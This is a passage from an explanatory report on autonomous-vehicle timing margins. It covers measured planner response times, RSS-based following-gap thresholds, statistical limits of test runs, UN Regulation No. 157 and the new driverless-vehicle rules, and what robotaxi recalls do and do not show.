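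The researchers measured response time in 500 simulation runs by making an object appear in front of the car and timing how long the car took to react. They used the 99th percentile, which was 0.319 s with the onboard planner and 0.450 s with the remote one. Switching from the remote planner to the onboard one took another 0.054 s if the onboard planner was already running at a low rate, and 0.096 s if it was inactive.

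These times give three states, shown here with the speeds, acceleration and braking of the worked example:

| Gap | State | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 28.3 m | Safe | Uses the remote planner |
| 25.6 to 28.3 m | Guarded | Keeps using the remote planner but prepares the onboard one |
| Below 25.6 m | Dangerous | Switches to the onboard planner and brakes |

The upper threshold is the gap required with the remote planner. The lower threshold is the gap required with the onboard planner, allowing for the time to switch to it. Preparing the onboard planner in advance reduces the lower threshold by 1.4 m.

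The thresholds are less cautious than they look. The 99th percentile of 500 runs depends on about five slow ones. To be 95 percent confident of covering the true value, the researchers would have had to use the second-slowest run. They also added an average switching time to a 99th-percentile response time, so a slow switch could exceed the allowance. They argue that an occasional slow cycle does little harm because the next one follows 0.1 s later, but this fails if network congestion slows several cycles in a row. They measure response time only until the software computes a command, which leaves out any delay in the brakes. A brake delay of 0.2 s would add 5 to 7 m to each gap.

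Dehler and colleagues also drove a real car eight times, using a second vehicle to create dangerous situations. The guarded state avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and gave the car time to prepare for a necessary one six times. In four cases the gap went straight from safe to dangerous. In simulation, the car spent less time using the remote planner at gaps that are dangerous under RSS. This is expected of a method that enforces the RSS rule, and the study did not measure whether the method prevented collisions.

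### From a curve to an operating limit

An engineer can turn a degradation curve into a limit, as in this example with invented figures. In a closed-loop test, a car whose software has a built-in delay of 0.15 s follows another car at 25 m/s. The engineer adds delay in coarse steps to find where failures start, then repeats the test around that point in steps of 0.025 s. The car completes 300 runs without a collision with 0.200 s of added delay, but collides in several runs with 0.225 s. The highest total delay tested without a collision is therefore 0.35 s.

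Collisions are rare near the start of the steep part, so it helps to record an earlier warning sign as well. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, counted a moment as a failure if the distance to a pedestrian fell below the RSS distance. A learning program varied the pedestrian's walking speed to cause as many such failures as possible, so the failure rate, as in the earlier searches for dangerous faults, does not estimate the rate in traffic.

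The engineer then has to allow for uncertainty in the test. After 300 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 collision-free runs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a number of runs equal to the inverse of the failure rate is not enough to detect the failure reliably. For example, a car that crashes on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 without a crash. If the delay measurement could be wrong by 0.02 s, the delay limit falls from 0.35 to 0.33 s.

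Errors missing from the test reduce the limit further. In the worked RSS example, 1 m of position error uses up as much of the gap as 0.03 s of delay, and an error of 1 m/s in the car's own speed uses up as much as 0.14 s. Such conversions work when the errors add in meters, but for steering, the engineer has to test the errors together.

Engineers then have to compare the limit with the rare long delays rather than the average. At ten cycles per second, software runs 36,000 cycles an hour and exceeds its 99th-percentile delay 360 times. Even a once-in-a-million-cycles delay would occur about every 28 hours.

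A fallback, such as switching to simpler software or stopping, has to start before the delay reaches the limit. If the fallback takes 0.15 s to take effect, the car must trigger it when the delay reaches 0.18 s. Software with a 99th-percentile delay of 0.30 s would trigger it more than 360 times an hour, too often for passengers to accept. The engineer then has to make the software faster, lengthen the gap or lower the speed.

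Under the RSS formula, a gap of 30.0 m is enough at 25 m/s when the response time is 0.5 s. If the response time rises to 0.8 s and the gap stays the same, both cars must slow to 19.7 m/s (71 km/h) or less.

### Why a limit does not transfer to another stack

The RSS formula applies to any driving stack, but each stack needs its own measured inputs. Hasuo quotes an example response time of 0.3 s, which gives a gap of 23.1 m in the worked example. In He and Shi's Autoware measurements, the slowest one percent of cycles took more than 1.037 s, which gives a gap of at least 49.0 m before adding the sensor's capture time and the brake delay. The lane-keeping experiments showed that the limit for steering also depends on the car's speed and the controller's gains.

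The same stack can have different limits in simulation and on the road. Dehler and colleagues' simulator supplied object detections directly, so their first response times left out the time taken by the sensors and detection software. For the real car, they used response times of 0.789 s for the onboard planner and 0.87 s for the remote one. Both values include 0.3 s that they added to make critical situations easier to create. Without it, the onboard response time was 0.489 s, about 50 percent longer than in simulation.

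Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about simulated limits. Even if a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving program, that does not validate it for another. A new program might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their reaction because the first program never provoked it. The argument also applies to software updates, so an engineer should repeat at least the tests around the old limit after any change to timing, sensing or control.

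### What the rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets minimum following distances for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive without driver input on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. For passenger cars, the minimum time headway rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, which is 26.7 m at that speed. Above 60 km/h, up to the maximum of 130 km/h, the car must follow the distance rules of the country it is in.

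With the acceleration and braking of the worked example, the required gap of 26.7 m at 60 km/h allows a response time of up to about 0.89 s, and the required 6.7 m at 20 km/h allows about 0.72 s. The minimum gap does not depend on the software's response time, but the regulation also requires the car to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes fully. A car with a longer response time therefore has to keep a larger gap. The collision-avoidance requirement does not apply if the vehicle ahead has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance.

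For cut-ins, the regulation comes closer to setting a response time. The car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed if the time to collision exceeds

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the speed difference. If the car is 10 m/s faster, this is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. Braking at 6 m/s² uses 8.3 m of it, and the remaining 3.5 m allows for a delay of 0.35 s. The time to collision counts from the moment the other vehicle's front tire is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that, so software that recognizes the cut-in early has more than 0.35 s to respond.

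The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously for failures and for a loss of detection range, and to manage every situation, "including failures". The manufacturer must base the maximum speed on how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect a target, and the system must lower that maximum when conditions or sensors worsen. A single sensor failure counts as severe only when another influence also affects safe operation. The provisions on following distance, cut-ins and self-checks set no limits on the noise or age of sensor data. A 2025 supplement deals with terminology and lane changes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

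In June 2026, a UN forum approved broader rules, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on July 30 giving countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

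The new rules rely more on general duties than on numbers. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reports that the draft of a parallel global technical regulation requires that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the car should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would explain how they determine that level of safety and apply it. They could use degradation curves as evidence, but two manufacturers could set different limits and each have a defensible case.

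The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement under which the UN adopts Regulation No. 157 and draft Regulation No. 185, so neither binds manufacturers there. It has joined the separate agreement that covers the global technical regulation, but the draft Sidley describes contains no following distance or maximum response time for American regulators to adopt.

### Deployed vehicles and recalls

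The published degradation curves come mostly from simulators, open-source software and research vehicles. Companies reveal much less about the software they operate, as the missing measurements in the Kayotee paper showed. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye used RSS in their test fleet, but calculating the fleet's margins also requires the response time and braking values.

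Recalls are a different kind of evidence because they describe defects in vehicles already on the road. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox filed recalls in 2026 concerning closed lanes, hand signals and smoke. These recalls do not identify sensor noise or delay itself as the defect.

This does not prove that the cars have adequate margins. A recall usually describes the situation a car handled badly, and a late or noisy measurement may have contributed without being mentioned. Smoke, for example, can scatter laser light and obscure camera images, so a car's poor handling of smoke may partly result from corrupted sensor data. A margin can also be too small for years without causing a crash if a long delay never coincides with hard braking by the vehicle ahead.

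The recalls also do not prove that the margins are too small. A car can enter a closed lane with accurate and timely data if its software misinterprets the cones. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need timestamped logs of the car's measurements and commands, and would also need to know the delay at which the same software fails in a controlled test.
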